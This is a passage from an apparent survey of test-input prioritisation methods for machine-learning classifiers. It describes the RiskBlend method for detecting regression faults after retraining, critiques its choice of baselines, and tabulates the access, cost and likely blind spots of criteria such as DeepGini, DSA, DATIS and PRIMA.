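Srinivasan and Raphael address a narrower problem. When a team retrains a model, some inputs that the old version classified correctly may now be wrong. Their RiskBlend method looks for these new errors, called regression faults, by combining four signals:

- the input's distance from known regression faults in a labelled validation set
- the change in the predicted probability between the two versions
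- whether the prediction crossed the boundary or moved while close to it
- the change in the input's nearest training neighbours

The third signal measures nearness to the decision boundary as the difference between the predicted probability and 0.5, so it does not search for a minimum perturbation. RiskBlend gives more weight to the signals that found regression faults early in the validation set.

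Srinivasan and Raphael ran 1,200 tests on four tabular datasets, which covered bank customers, incomes, hospital patients and credit cards. They used five kinds of classifier and four kinds of update, such as adding features or changing how the data is prepared. RiskBlend beat DeepGini, MLPrior and a version of DATIS in all 80 combinations of dataset, classifier and update. Its average APFD, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.860 to 0.956 across the four datasets, and it led DeepGini by 0.13 to 0.22.

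The comparison strongly favours RiskBlend because the other methods use only the new model. A regression fault always involves a changed prediction, so a team could check every input whose prediction differs between the two versions. If retraining changed 10% of the predictions, checking those first in random order would give an APFD of about 0.95. On the credit card data, this rule would at least match RiskBlend's 0.860 unless the update had changed more than 28% of the predictions. The study compared RiskBlend only with DeepGini, DATIS, MLPrior and random order, so it is unclear how much RiskBlend improves on checking changed predictions first.

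### Access, cost and likely blind spots

The last column below follows from how each criterion works, since few studies sort the errors that a ranking misses by kind.

| Criterion | Access needed | Cost | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence, margin, entropy, DeepGini | Output probabilities | One forward pass per input | Confident errors |
| Boundary distance | Gradients, or many predictions | From 3 passes per input (RR-Fast) to over a million (Boundary Attack) | Errors far from the boundary |
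| CertPri | Gradients, or many predictions | About 60 gradients per input | Errors where the predicted probability changes slowly |
| DSA | Activations and training data | Comparison with the stored training inputs | Errors that resemble training examples of the predicted class |
| DATIS | Features and labelled training data | Search for nearest neighbours | Errors whose neighbours have the predicted class |
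| PRIMA | The model's internals and labelled examples | Many altered inputs and models, plus training a ranker | Errors that survive the alterations |
| MLPrior and other learned rankers | Labelled errors, and often altered models | Feature extraction and training a ranker | Kinds of error missing from the labelled examples |
| NCIP | Saved training checkpoints | About 30 forward passes per input | Errors that stayed the same throughout training |
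| DuFP | Features and labelled training data | Search for nearest neighbours in every class | Errors in dense parts of the predicted class |
| RiskBlend | Both model versions, training data and a labelled validation set | Predictions from both versions and two neighbour searches | Errors that both versions make |
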